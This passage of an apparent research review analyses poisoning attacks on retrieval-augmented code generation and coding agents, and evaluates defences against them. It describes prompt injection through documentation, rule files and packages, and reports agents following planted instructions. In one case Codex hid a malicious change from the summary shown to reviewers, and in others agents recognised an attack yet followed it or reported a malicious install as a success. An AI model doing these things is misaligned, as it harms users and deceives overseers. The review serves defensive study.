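However, the two budgets are counted differently. When the attacker knew the query, the team chose seven entries for each one, but when the queries were hidden, a single set of entries had to work for all 12,053. Attacking every query with its own seven entries would take more than 84,000 placements, although many would be repeats because the stock contained only 12,053 vulnerable functions.

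A fairer comparison is the number of queries that each planted entry affects. If *h* is the share of queries that retrieve a vulnerable example, |*Q*| is the number of queries the attack is meant to cover, and *n* is the number of entries planted, then

$$\text{queries affected per entry} = \frac{h \times |Q|}{n}$$

With one entry for one known query, this is 0.38. In the hidden-query test, it is 0.45 at a proportion of 20% (0.09 × 12,053 / 2,411) and 0.42 at 100%, so the attacker who could not see the queries did slightly better by this measure. The true difference is uncertain because the known-query figure leaves out any other queries that the planted entry might also have affected, but there is no sign of an advantage in the thousands from knowing the queries.

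Knowing the query is still valuable because it lets the attacker target a specific victim. Someone who wants to compromise one company's login page needs a few entries that match that request, rather than thousands of vulnerable functions that affect strangers. Planting a few entries unnoticed is also much easier than doubling the size of a knowledge base unnoticed.

### How blind was the blind attacker?

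The attacker could still learn a lot about the hidden queries, because each one described a function in the dataset that filled the knowledge base. An attacker who studied the knowledge base was therefore also studying the subjects of all the queries. At a proportion of 100%, the attacker planted the closest vulnerable match for every clean function, and that match was probably often the same function before its security patch. Every query would then have had a closely matched poisoned entry, as in the known-query test.

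This probably explains why both tests reached 42%, so the match between the two numbers says little about what query knowledge is worth.

The two attacks also perform differently under BM25. With seven entries per known query, BM25 retrieved a vulnerable example for only 7% of queries, compared with 43% when 100% of the knowledge base was poisoned. BM25 matched these queries poorly, so it often missed entries chosen to fit them. Poisoning 100% of the knowledge base made half of its entries vulnerable, so even a poor match was vulnerable almost half the time.

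At every proportion, both retrievers returned fewer vulnerable examples than random choice would have. As in the known-query test, the clean knowledge base contained the correct answer to each query, which favoured the clean entries.

Choosing typical functions doesn't seem to have helped either. If typical functions attracted more queries, the first 20% of planted entries would have had a larger effect than the later ones. Instead, the share of vulnerable examples under embedding retrieval rose in almost equal steps of seven to nine points. This may be because the test had one query for each function, so no task was more popular than another. Real programmers ask for some things far more often than others, and an attacker who knew which ones could affect more queries with each entry.

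Poison chosen without knowing the query may also do less damage once retrieved. Among queries that retrieved a vulnerable example, the vulnerability rate for path traversal was 0.69 when the attacker knew the query and 0.51 when the attacker did not. The rate for SQL injection fell from 0.62 to 0.48, though the rate for cross-site request forgery barely changed. A generator has less to copy from a function that only loosely fits the request. But these rates combine results from both retrievers, and BM25 supplied a larger share of the vulnerable examples when the query was hidden, so BM25's poor matches may explain some of the drop.

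### Inventing the victim's request

For each snippet, the attacker in DrainCode invents the start of a function that someone might be writing when the system retrieves that snippet. The attacker then tunes the hidden sequence on the snippet and the invented code together.

Inventing requests that fit a snippet is a sensible approach because a snippet reaches the prompt only if it resembles the user's request. The attacker can therefore ignore requests that would never retrieve the snippet, and the invented requests are likely to have something in common with the real ones that would.

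Wang and colleagues tested whether this step matters by tuning the sequence on other kinds of requests. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the generated answers. For comparison, it includes the clean figures from the main experiment with DeepSeek-Coder.

| Request used for tuning | RepoEval | Odex |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 313.8 | 83.4 |
| Empty request | 422.7 | 80.5 |
| Fragments taken from the retrieved code | 388.1 | 428.8 |
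| Random, unrelated request from the same benchmark | 597.6 | 399.0 |
| Invented request that fits the snippet | 1,023.9 | 889.8 |

Tuning with an empty request achieved almost nothing. On Odex, the answers were no longer than without an attack, and on RepoEval they were about as long as with a random, untuned sequence, where answers averaged 412 tokens. Random requests from the benchmark worked better, despite being unrelated to the snippet, but they added less than half as many tokens as the invented requests on both sets of tasks.

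The language model's invented requests were good guesses about one snippet, and they helped the attacker more than the random requests, which were real benchmark tasks about something else. The gap on RepoEval may be even larger than the table shows, because nearly all the answers under the full attack stopped at the length limit.

This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that an attacker can meet the generation condition without knowing the real queries. It doesn't show the same for the retrieval condition, because the invented request helps make the generator write more once it has the snippet but does nothing to get the snippet retrieved.

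The tuning did not use the victims' queries, but the attack's setup still depended on them. The researchers planted one to three poisoned snippets per query, aiming to have at least one retrieved. An attacker who doesn't know the queries cannot plant a fixed number for each one.

Under the paper's threat model, an attacker who knows nothing about victims' queries could poison an entire code collection and publish it on Hugging Face. Any query from someone who uses the collection would then retrieve poisoned code. This would take a great deal of computing. With the fastest settings, preparing poison took 216 seconds on RepoEval and 53 seconds on Odex. If those times are per snippet, as seems likely, poisoning all 34,000 items of Odex's documentation would take about three weeks on the team's hardware. RepoEval's collection has 1.7 million files, and poisoning one snippet in each would take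 more than eleven years. An attacker could rent more processors or poison only part of the collection, but partial poisoning would again leave some queries unaffected.

### How predictable are programming requests?

A reported attack success rate usually assumes that the victim makes the request the attacker prepared for. To estimate the damage to a working system, we also need to know how often that happens. Let *T* be the set of tasks the attacker has prepared for, π<sub>t</sub> the share of all requests that ask for task *t*, *r*<sub>t</sub> the chance that the retriever returns the poisoned entry for such a request, and *g*<sub>t</sub> the chance that the generator then does what the attacker wants. Leaving aside accidental hits on other tasks, the share of all requests that the attack corrupts is

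$$D = \sum_{t \in T} \pi_t \, r_t \, g_t$$

The tests of CodePoisonRAG measured *r* and *g* for 85 tasks, but not π. The product of *r* and *g* averaged 0.93 for Code Llama. If those 85 tasks made up 1% of a company's requests, the attack would corrupt a little under 1% of its generated programs, rather than 93%. That could still be serious, since an attacker may need only one exploitable login page.

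These experiments do not measure π for real programmers. Some requests are surely common, such as logging a user in, uploading a file, querying a database or drawing a chart. An attacker could guess these without inside information, and several of them are prone to serious weaknesses.

However, popular tasks also have more competition. Public code is full of file-upload examples, many of which may end up in the same knowledge base as the attacker's entry. ImportSnare's success rate for matplotlib began to rise once the team had poisoned more than 3% of the documents that mention the library. Poisoning the same share for a more popular library would mean planting more documents. Unusual tasks have less competition, but few people ask for them. In the formula, π and *r* probably tend to move in opposite directions, so the tasks that are easiest to predict may be the hardest to attack with a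 single entry. Gadey and colleagues did not test this trade-off, because each of their entries competed with code that had mostly been written for other purposes.

An attacker who targets a library can know less about victims' queries. Ye and colleagues asked two models 100 times each to complete a line that imports a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time, and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. If generated programs rely on the same few libraries, an attacker can guess which documentation will be useful without knowing what any programmer wants to build. However, the experiment measured which packages the models usually choose, and programmers often use a knowledge base because they need something less common.

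ImportSnare also assumes that the attacker can collect many realistic queries. Ye and colleagues report that each poisoned document needed only about three matching proxy queries, but the attacker first had to gather a much larger pool to find those matches. They reasonably expect the attack to work better when the pool more closely resembles real requests, but they did not vary the source of the proxies to measure the effect.

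Good proxies for victims' queries may become harder to find. Ye and colleagues note that the number of new questions on Stack Overflow has dropped to its 2009 level as programmers turn to language models. People now ask these questions in private chats, which an outside attacker cannot read. Older public questions remain available, but they cover older libraries and may be worded differently from a request to an assistant.

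How easily an attacker can guess a query also depends on its form. In RepoEval, the query is the unfinished code in the programmer's editor. For an open-source project, an attacker can read the surrounding files and the list of planned features, and may be able to predict the next function fairly well. For a private project, they would have to guess internal names and structure. A plain-English request is easier to guess, but an agent may break it into several searches that the user never sees.

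### Do the test queries flatter the attacks?

Gadey and colleagues paired each poisoned entry with a query describing the function it was supposed to perform. All 85 entries reached the prompt, but this mainly shows that the retriever can match a function with its own description, as good retrievers are built to do. Lin and colleagues tested the same Jina embedding model on ordinary code and found that it ranked the right function in the top five for 91% of queries and in the top ten for 93%. Gadey and colleagues also used a re-ranker, so a perfect score on 85 well-matched queries is not very surprising.

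Rewording the queries doesn't remove this advantage, because they still describe the poisoned function. Whoever writes the description knows what the function does and tends to mention its distinctive features. A programmer who has never seen the function may leave those features out, add requirements, or describe the problem instead of the solution.

Lin and colleagues' queries have a similar weakness. The queries described the repaired functions, and the poisoned code was often so close to those functions that the same description fitted both.

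Ye and colleagues did more to separate the attacker's proxy queries from the test queries by holding some queries back, although these came from the same datasets as the proxy queries. A stricter test would draw the proxy queries from one source, such as Stack Overflow, and the test queries from another, such as a company's assistant logs.

Gadey and colleagues' 50 CyberSecEval tasks were the most independent of the poison. The success rate on them was 12%, which includes any flaws the model would have produced without the poison. An attacker with a good idea of what a company is building should do better, and one who plants the same 85 functions in a general code collection would probably do worse.

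## Which defences work against corrupted output?

A defence can target the retrieval condition by trying to keep poisoned entries out of the prompt, or the generation condition by trying to make the generator less likely to follow them. A third option is to check the finished code, which does not stop the attack but may catch corrupted output before anyone uses it. Length limits help somewhat against DrainCode but not against these attacks, because corrupted code is usually of normal length.

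### Keeping poisoned entries out of the knowledge base

A provenance check records who wrote each entry and where the operator got it, and admits only entries from trusted sources. It targets the retrieval condition, because a retriever can't return an entry that the operator never indexed. It also doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. But it excludes much of the public code that makes a knowledge base useful, and it fails when the attacker is a trusted source, such as the malicious colleague in the renaming attack. Ye and colleagues also expect some poisoned pages to pass companies' internal reviews, but they did not test how many a review would catch.

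Removing invisible characters also defends at the retrieval stage. It stops RAG-Pull, but an attacker who knew about the filter could use visible text instead, such as VenomRACG's marker names.

Scanning entries for known weaknesses covers more attacks, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary public code. In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the Java code in CodeSearchNet, a widely used public collection. Of 841 samples that called functions for random numbers, 684 relied on weak randomness, which can make passwords or session keys guessable. An operator who rejected those 684 would lose about four-fifths of the samples, presumably almost all written without malice.

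A scanner can detect some flaws from a single line, such as a C call that writes text into a fixed-size buffer without a limit. The poisoned log-download function is harder to detect, because the scanner must determine that the call replacing the path check doesn't check anything. Gadey and colleagues did not scan their 85 poisoned entries, so it is unclear how many would have passed. Scanning can't stop HACKODE or the renaming attack, because their reference code has no vulnerability.

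### Detectors of poisoned code

Other tools look for signs of tampering instead of vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues tried three of them on VenomRACG.

Activation clustering groups entries by the vectors the retriever computes for them, on the assumption that poisoned entries will form a group of their own. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and flags entries that lie unusually far along it. For an entry with vector *v*<sub>i</sub>, an average vector *v̄* and a direction *u*, the score is

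$$\text{score}_i = \big((v_i - \bar{v}) \cdot u\big)^2$$

KillBadCode examines tokens instead of vectors. It learns which token sequences are common in code, then removes every entry containing a token that breaks those patterns.

The table gives the share of planted entries that each detector flagged. DeadCode is an older attack whose marker is code that never runs.

| Word | Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
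|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | DeadCode | 91% | 2% | 69% |
| given | BadCode | 82% | 4% | 69% |
| given | VenomRACG | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| file | DeadCode | 95% | 7% | 100% |
| file | BadCode | 78% | 4% | 100% |
| file | VenomRACG | 55% | 0% | 70% |
| get | DeadCode | 61% | 15% | 100% |
| get | BadCode | 72% | 6% | 100% |
| get | VenomRACG | 75% | 0% | 55% |

Spectral signatures found none of VenomRACG's entries, but they also missed at least 85% of the older attacks' entries, so this result is only weak evidence that VenomRACG is stealthier. For "get", activation clustering found more of VenomRACG's entries than of either older attack's, although Li and colleagues write that it consistently found fewer.

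The comparison also used unequal amounts of poison. The team considered all the attacks effectively undetectable with ten planted entries each, then gave the older attacks more entries until they succeeded about as often as VenomRACG. The older attacks' percentages are consistent with 45 planted entries for "given" and 323 for the other two words, while VenomRACG's are consistent with ten in each of two settings. Matching success rates is a reasonable way to compare attackers who want the same result. But more poison gives a detector a clearer pattern to find, so the test doesn't show that a single VenomRACG entry is harder to spot than a single BadCode entry.

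KillBadCode removed 55% to 70% of VenomRACG's poisoned entries, but it did so by accident and removed ordinary code too. None of the tokens it flagged was a marker, and it flagged the same tokens in a clean knowledge base. A detector that deleted 65% of all entries at random would also catch about 65% of the poisoned ones. Li and colleagues do not report how many clean entries each detector flagged, so activation clustering's results could be partly accidental too.

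VenomRACG uses marker names that are common in vulnerable code to evade detectors of this kind, so this test was against an attacker who had prepared for the defence. CodePoisonRAG's entries have no shared marker for such tools to find, but Gadey and colleagues chose false safety comments for each type of weakness, so several entries may contain the same sentence. A search for repeated comments might find these entries, but an attacker who knew of the search could leave the comments out, since the attack worked almost as well without them.

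### Adding security advice to the prompt

Lin and colleagues published CodeGuarder in April 2025. The group included the team that had tested planted vulnerable functions two months earlier. CodeGuarder works on the generation condition by retrieving security advice along with example code, in the hope that the generator will avoid a flaw even if the example contains it.

To prepare the advice, a language model reads each vulnerable function in ReposVul together with its patch. It then writes a record of what the code does, why it was vulnerable and how the patch fixed it, with short code examples. Some functions were vulnerable for several reasons, so 12,053 pairs of functions and patches produced about 15,000 records.

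When a request arrives, a language model divides it into sub-tasks, such as allocating memory and copying text. For each sub-task *q*<sub>i</sub>, CodeGuarder retrieves the two records *S*<sub>i</sub> whose descriptions match it best. It then estimates the sub-task's risk by adding up the weights of those records:

$$W_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} w_j$$

The weights come from an earlier count of errors in code written by language models. A record about null pointers (references to memory that isn't there) has a weight of 0.40, one about buffer overflows about 0.26, and one about a weakness missing from the count 0.01. CodeGuarder keeps the five riskiest sub-tasks, *K*, and adds them and their advice to the request *Q* and the retrieved code *E*:

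$$P = Q + E + \sum_{i \in K} (q_i + S_i)$$

This formula explains why 84 of Gadey and colleagues' 85 poisoned entries still reached the prompt when they tested CodeGuarder. The system adds advice but does not change *E*, so the generator receives both the poisoned function and a warning. Unchanged retrieval should have returned all 85 entries again, and Gadey and colleagues do not explain why one, for cross-site scripting, was missing.

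### CodeGuarder's own results

Lin and colleagues tested four generators on CyberSecEval tasks, with a clean knowledge base and two poisoned ones. In the first poisoned one, the attacker knew the queries and planted five vulnerable functions for each query. In the second, the attacker didn't know the queries and planted a vulnerable match for 10% of the clean functions. The security rate is the share of programs in which an automatic detector found no flaw, averaged over C, C++, Java and Python.

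| Knowledge base | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.84% | 73.08% | 12.24 | 20.12% |
| Poisoned, queries known | 50.57% | 66.52% | 15.95 | 31.53% |
| Poisoned, queries hidden | 60.05% | 73.20% | 13.15 | 21.91% |

The paper's abstract gives relative gains, which look larger than the changes in percentage points. Much of the gain is also unrelated to poisoning, since CodeGuarder's advice made code safer even with a clean knowledge base. When the attacker knew the queries, poisoning lowered the security rate by 10.3 points without CodeGuarder and 6.6 points with it, so the advice removed only about a third of the poison's effect. For DeepSeek-V3, the generator with the largest reported gain, it removed almost none of the effect (the drop was 8.7 points without CodeGuarder and 8.1 with it). When the attacker did not know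 the queries, poisoning lowered the rate by less than one point even without a defence, so that test provides little evidence of resistance to attack.

The benefit varied greatly by weakness. With DeepSeek-V3, CodeGuarder prevented 89% of memory bounds errors, 36% of SQL injection flaws, 8% of path traversal flaws and 5% of cross-site scripting flaws. There were only 13 cases of cross-site scripting, all in JavaScript, for which CodeGuarder had no advice. The path traversal result is more worrying. The ranking of sub-tasks may be the cause, because path traversal and most other web weaknesses have the minimum weight of 0.01. In a long request, advice about memory could displace advice about file paths.

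The automatic detector is another source of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues cite its precision of 96%, so it raises few false alarms, but precision doesn't measure how many flaws it misses. Every missed flaw is counted as secure code in the security rates. Code worked slightly more often with CodeGuarder, as pass@1 rose for all four generators on two standard sets of programming tasks.

### CodeGuarder against CodePoisonRAG

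The later test by Gadey and colleagues was harder for CodeGuarder because each poisoned entry closely matched the expected request. The table gives the number of successful attacks without and with CodeGuarder.

| Weakness | Queries | Qwen 3.5 9B | Code Llama 13B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 10 | 7 → 2 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 9 |
| Command injection | 5 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 5 |
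| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 6 → 1 | 10 → 9 | 9 → 5 |
| SQL injection | 10 | 7 → 2 | 9 → 5 | 7 → 5 |
| Code injection | 10 | 10 → 9 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 9 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 10 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 10 | 10 → 5 | 10 → 7 | 10 → 9 |
| Input validation and memory errors in C | 20 | 18 → 9 | 20 → 16 | 12 → 5 |
| All | 85 | 68 → 34 | 79 → 60 | 68 → 51 |

CodeGuarder halved the number of successful attacks on Qwen but cut it by only a quarter for the other two generators. The answers still resembled the poisoned entries, and their average CodeBLEU similarity fell from about 0.6 to 0.5. Gadey and colleagues suggest that CodeGuarder's advice steered Code Llama towards safer deserialisation, but the attack succeeded on five queries both with and without it.

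Some of the remaining flaws would have appeared without poison. Code Llama produced the relevant weakness in 25 answers when given clean entries and no advice. If the advice did not raise that number, the poison still caused at least 35 of the 60 successful attacks with the defence, compared with 54 of the 79 without it. CodeGuarder therefore removed at most about a third of the poison's effect on Code Llama, similar to the average in its own tests.

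The choice of judge matters less here than it did for the undefended attack. CodeGuarder lowered the success rate for Qwen by 40 points according to one judge and 39 according to the other. It also made the average request use about 1.8 times as many tokens and take about 1.8 times as long.

In both teams' tests, the attacker did not know about CodeGuarder. An attacker who did could choose weaknesses that it handles badly, or write comments that appear to follow its advice. They could also try to poison the advice, which both teams assumed was clean.

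### Checking the finished code

The usual checks on generated code each catch some kinds of functional corruption and miss others.

| Check | Code that fails | Vulnerable code | Hostile package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Caught on the inputs they cover | Missed unless the tests include an attack | Caught only if the package is missing or behaves differently |
| Static analysis | Catches syntax errors and some other mistakes | Catches some known patterns | Missed without a separate check of names |
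| Review by a language model | Catches some errors | Catches many flaws, with false alarms | Catches some suspicious names |
| Approved package list | Catches imports of packages that don't exist | Missed | Caught if the name is not on the list |

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can miss most vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues ran Bandit, a common security scanner for Python, on the 100 GPT-4o programs they had used to check their judge, DeepSeek-R1. Their percentages imply that Bandit flagged 11 of the 52 vulnerable programs, compared with 37 for DeepSeek-R1, though Bandit raised only three false alarms.

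Checks after generation can still add to earlier defences. If poisoned entries reach the prompt for a share *r* of targeted requests, the generator reproduces the flaw in a share *g* of those, and a later check catches a share *c* of the flawed programs, the share that gets through is

$$r \, g \, (1 - c)$$

For Code Llama with CodeGuarder, *r* × *g* was 0.71. A scanner with Bandit's detection rate would reduce that to about 0.56, and a reviewer with DeepSeek-R1's rate to about 0.20. These are rough estimates because the detection rates come from tests on different programs, and flaws that survive security advice may be harder to spot. An attacker who knew which scanner the victim used could test poisoned entries against it.

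### Catching the attacker's package

Ye and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3 could detect ImportSnare by asking it to look for harmful code or suspicious packages in the retrieved documents, in the complete prompt, and in the generated answer. It worked best on the complete prompt, perhaps because several pages recommending the same unfamiliar package look more suspicious together. It was less accurate on answers, which take the least compute to check.

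The detector performed poorly on individual documents, which Ye and colleagues attribute partly to many of the retrieved documents being clean. But a detector should leave clean documents unflagged, so the detection rate may understate how well it recognised poisoned ones. Ye and colleagues did not measure false alarms or adapt the attack to avoid the detector.

They also considered blocking package recommendations or strings of gibberish in documents, but rejected both because legitimate documentation contains them. An operator could instead remove comments from retrieved code before it reaches the generator. This would remove ImportSnare's recommendation and HACKODE's hidden sequence, but also useful explanations. An attacker who expected this could put the false package name in the example's import line instead.

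An approved list is a more dependable defence against malicious packages. A list that contained only genuine packages and required an exact match would have blocked all 21 false names in the ImportSnare tests. Checking that a package exists in the public registry is not enough, because the attacker can upload a malicious package there. The check against the approved list also has to run before installation, because many malicious packages do their damage while they are being installed.

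Ye and colleagues did not test a list of approved packages, and they worry that one would strengthen models' existing preference for a few popular libraries. This would be a drawback for a public coding assistant, but less of one for a company that already restricts which packages its programmers can use. An attacker who knew of the list would have to compromise an approved package or switch to planting vulnerabilities, which the list would not prevent.

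### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a bad program gets through, the operator needs to find the entry that caused it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer for a related problem, in which an attacker poisons the examples used to fine-tune a code-completion model.

CodeTracer starts with a bad completion that a user has reported. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in a structured record, leaving out details such as variable names, and extracts the malicious snippet *ĉ*. The system then splits each training example *d* into functions *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>n</sub> and scores it by its closest match:

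$$H(\hat{c}, d) = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \operatorname{sim}\big(f(\hat{c}), f(d_i)\big)$$

Here *f* is an embedding model for code. Taking the highest score keeps a short malicious passage from being overlooked in a long file. Finally, a language model compares the best-scoring examples with the record to determine which ones show the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on 80,000 clean examples, usually with 20 poisoned ones mixed in, and report high accuracy against ten attacks. Two of those attacks were designed to evade CodeTracer, whereas CodeGuarder was not tested against attacks designed to evade it. They also compared CodeTracer with RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which trace wrong answers to poisoned entries in retrieval systems.

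The search should be much easier in retrieval-augmented code generation. If the operator logs which entries went into each prompt, there may be only three or ten suspects. But comparing behaviour would not identify HACKODE's answers or renamed code, because only the generated program is unsafe. The operator could instead repeat the request without one entry at a time and see whether the flaw disappears. For an entry *e*<sub>j</sub>, the effect is

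$$\Delta_j = P(\text{flaw} \mid q, E) - P(\text{flaw} \mid q, E \setminus \{e_j\})$$

Removing retrieved entries one at a time would work well against a single poisoned entry. In an ImportSnare attack, seven of the ten retrieved entries might recommend the same package. Removing one would then change little, so the operator would have to remove entries in groups.

Tracing also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a missing security check may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. After deleting the poisoned entry, the operator can use the same log to find which existing programs need checking.

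## Do these attacks work on current models and deployed tools?

Most of the evidence on poisoned code generation comes from models that are now old or small. Code Llama, which had the highest attack success rates in both studies of vulnerable example code, dates from 2023, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The DrainCode tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Gadey and colleagues tested a recent model, Qwen 3.5, but in a 9-billion-parameter version. They ran all three generators on a laptop's graphics card and switched off the built-in reasoning modes. The leading coding tools of late 2026 use much larger models that reason before they answer, and they run as agents that search for files, execute commands and install software.

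The attack mechanism carries over to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, but the success rate could therefore be very different from the 93% on Code Llama. A frontier model might detect the missing check in a poisoned function, or have learned a safer method well enough to ignore the example. It might also follow the retrieved material more closely, which would make the attack more effective.

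Tests on deployed agents in 2026 only partly fill this gap, because most involved planting bad packages or hostile instructions rather than vulnerable functions.

### Poisoned documentation in Claude Code

The test most like ImportSnare is a March 2026 audit of Context Hub, an open-source service that gives coding agents community-written documentation. Mickey Shmueli describes the audit in LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. The installation commands and code examples in each guide used a package that did not exist. Each guide also told the agent to add the package to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing project instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session.

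Shmueli ran Claude Code 240 times with Anthropic's small, medium and large models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

| Model | Runs | Fake package in code and dependency list | CLAUDE.md changed | User warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 | 80 | 71 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 80 | 35 | 46 | 38 |
| Opus | 80 | 0 | 15 | 39 |

Opus never wrote the package into the code, but in 15 runs it recorded the package as a project dependency in CLAUDE.md. In some sessions, Sonnet flagged the package as suspicious but added it anyway.

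The runs also hint at how much it matters that Gadey and colleagues switched off reasoning. Sonnet added the fake package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort settings and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Haiku added it in every run at all four settings. Since more effort helped Sonnet but not Haiku, it would be risky to assume that reasoning would have stopped the poisoned functions.

Several features of the test favoured the attack. The agent had instructions to use Context Hub and follow the documentation's setup steps, and the user asked for the poisoned guide by name, so the test assumed that the agent would retrieve it. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy and did not try to get them accepted into the public collection. Shmueli develops a competing service, but the script that checked the files looked for exact package names, which leaves little room for bias in the scoring.

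Context Hub's maintainers had not publicly acknowledged a vulnerability report filed on 12 March, according to Shmueli, and had left proposed security fixes unreviewed.

Upstash responded much faster to a flaw in Context7, a similar service with more than 8 million downloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that anyone who registered a library there could attach instructions for AI assistants, and Context7 passed them on unfiltered. Researchers at Noma Labs used the flaw to make an assistant send out a project's secret settings and delete local files. They told Upstash on 18 February 2026, and the company released a fix five days later. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* lists versions up to 2.1.2 as vulnerable. The attack was prompt injection through a documentation service, and the demonstration did not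 involve corrupted code.

Other researchers have put the payload in example code. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which openly malicious instructions to coding agents never succeeded under strong defences, but the same payload succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when it was hidden in documentation that the agent reused. According to Promptfoo's *Agent Implicit Doc Execution*, the payload was in the code examples and configuration templates of skills, and the tested models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-4.7. This attack is closer to a poisoned code example than the package tests are, although the planted code was openly harmful when run, rather than just missing a check.

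### Are stronger models safer?

Opus did better than Haiku on Context Hub, but the pattern was reversed for another attack, PackHallu. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack, which uses rule files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. These files contain instructions for how an agent should work on a project, and programmers often download ones written by strangers. The attacker writes a passage instructing the agent to replace a popular package with the attacker's version, tunes it on a local agent, and then adds it to a rule file.

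The team put harmless stand-ins for the malicious packages on a private registry, where the agents could install them. The table gives the share of tasks for which the agent's code imported the attacker's package. The attacker had tuned the passage on OpenHands, an open-source agent, running a model that is not in the table.

| Agent and model | pandas | numpy | matplotlib | scipy | seaborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
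| OpenHands, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 27.9% | 45.6% | 30.2% | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 94.9% | 100% | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.3-Codex | 90.5% | 19.5% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 93.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 97.9% | 38.6% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 59.0% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 52.2% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 87.2% |

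These tests also checked whether the program ran and triggered the package's hidden code, which the ImportSnare tests did not. For GPT-5.5, the rate at which this happened was within four percentage points of the import rate for every package.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow rule files more closely. The small Qwen model fits that explanation, but GPT-5.5 averaged 76% across the five packages and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 98%, so the trend is inconsistent. The numpy column may also be unreliable, because for one agent the paper gives 81.8% in its main results and 24.7% in a later table that appears to describe the same setup.

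The conflict with the Context Hub results may come from where the text appeared. Agents are supposed to obey a rule file, but they can weigh documentation against what they already know. The models also came from different companies. Neither test supports the general claim that newer or larger models are safer from a poisoned knowledge base. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer generations than any in the table.

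PackHallu also skips retrieval, because the agent always loads the rule file. The attack was much weaker on tasks that involved reorganising an existing project, succeeding on 8 of 43. The team suggests that the surrounding code diluted the malicious passage. Another likely reason is that the existing files already imported the genuine package, which gave the agent a correct example.

Screening the rule files was unreliable. A detector that used GPT-5 as a judge missed 20 of 100 malicious files and wrongly flagged 34 of 100 clean ones, which also contain instructions to an agent.

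Hostile rules can also corrupt the program itself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration against OpenAI's Codex in which a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting, the agent instead followed the file and added a five-minute delay to the program, along with a comment that kept the change out of the summary shown to reviewers. NVIDIA gives no success rate over repeated runs. OpenAI received the report in July 2025 and decided in August to make no changes, reasoning that an attacker whose library is already running can do comparable harm without the agent. NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment.

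### What changes when the agent can run code

An agent that runs its own code can catch some corrupted output before the user sees it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues examined all 87 of Claude Code's numpy tasks. In 33 of them, the agent first imported the attacker's package, found that the import failed, and went back to the real numpy instead of installing the missing package. The attack succeeded on 27 others, so Claude Code wrote the malicious import in at least 60 of the 87 tasks. In three of the successful attacks, the agent had identified the passage as an attack and still followed it.

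The same habit should expose many of the broken programs caused by altered example code, if the agent has tests that cover the error. It would not reveal a missing path check.

Running code also adds a risk that ordinary code generation does not have, because a malicious package can act before anyone reads the program. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with project files that sent the agent to an untrusted package registry. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that would steal secrets, and refused to continue. Sonnet 4.6 in the same tool usually installed the package and reported success. When the team asked Sonnet for a security review afterwards, it identified the problem in all ten runs, but the package's code had already run.

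The surrounding software mattered as much as the model. With the same project and a registry on the local machine, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the registry was on an outside website, Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to a pause before Claude Code executes a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's instructions. An attack's success rate against a model alone may therefore be a poor predictor of its success rate against a product built on that model.

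Their result on old package versions is the most relevant to vulnerable example code. The team listed versions with published vulnerabilities in a project's requirements file, and the agents installed them in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 43 of its 60 runs, but only after installing the package. In a separate test on one such version, Sonnet 4.6 refused in two of ten runs with the ordinary request and in all ten when told to check versions for known flaws. So a model can know about a weakness and still not check for it during another task. A frontier model might copy a flaw from a retrieved function for the same reason, though this test did not involve writing code.

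Agents can also be led to run a harmful command through a series of ordinary steps. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. Claude Code set up a project with no obvious malicious content, hit a routine error, and ran the suggested fix. The fix fetched a hidden program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Bagmar and Saraf found that agents always refused a package suggested only by an error message, but that caution evidently does not extend to every suggested fix.

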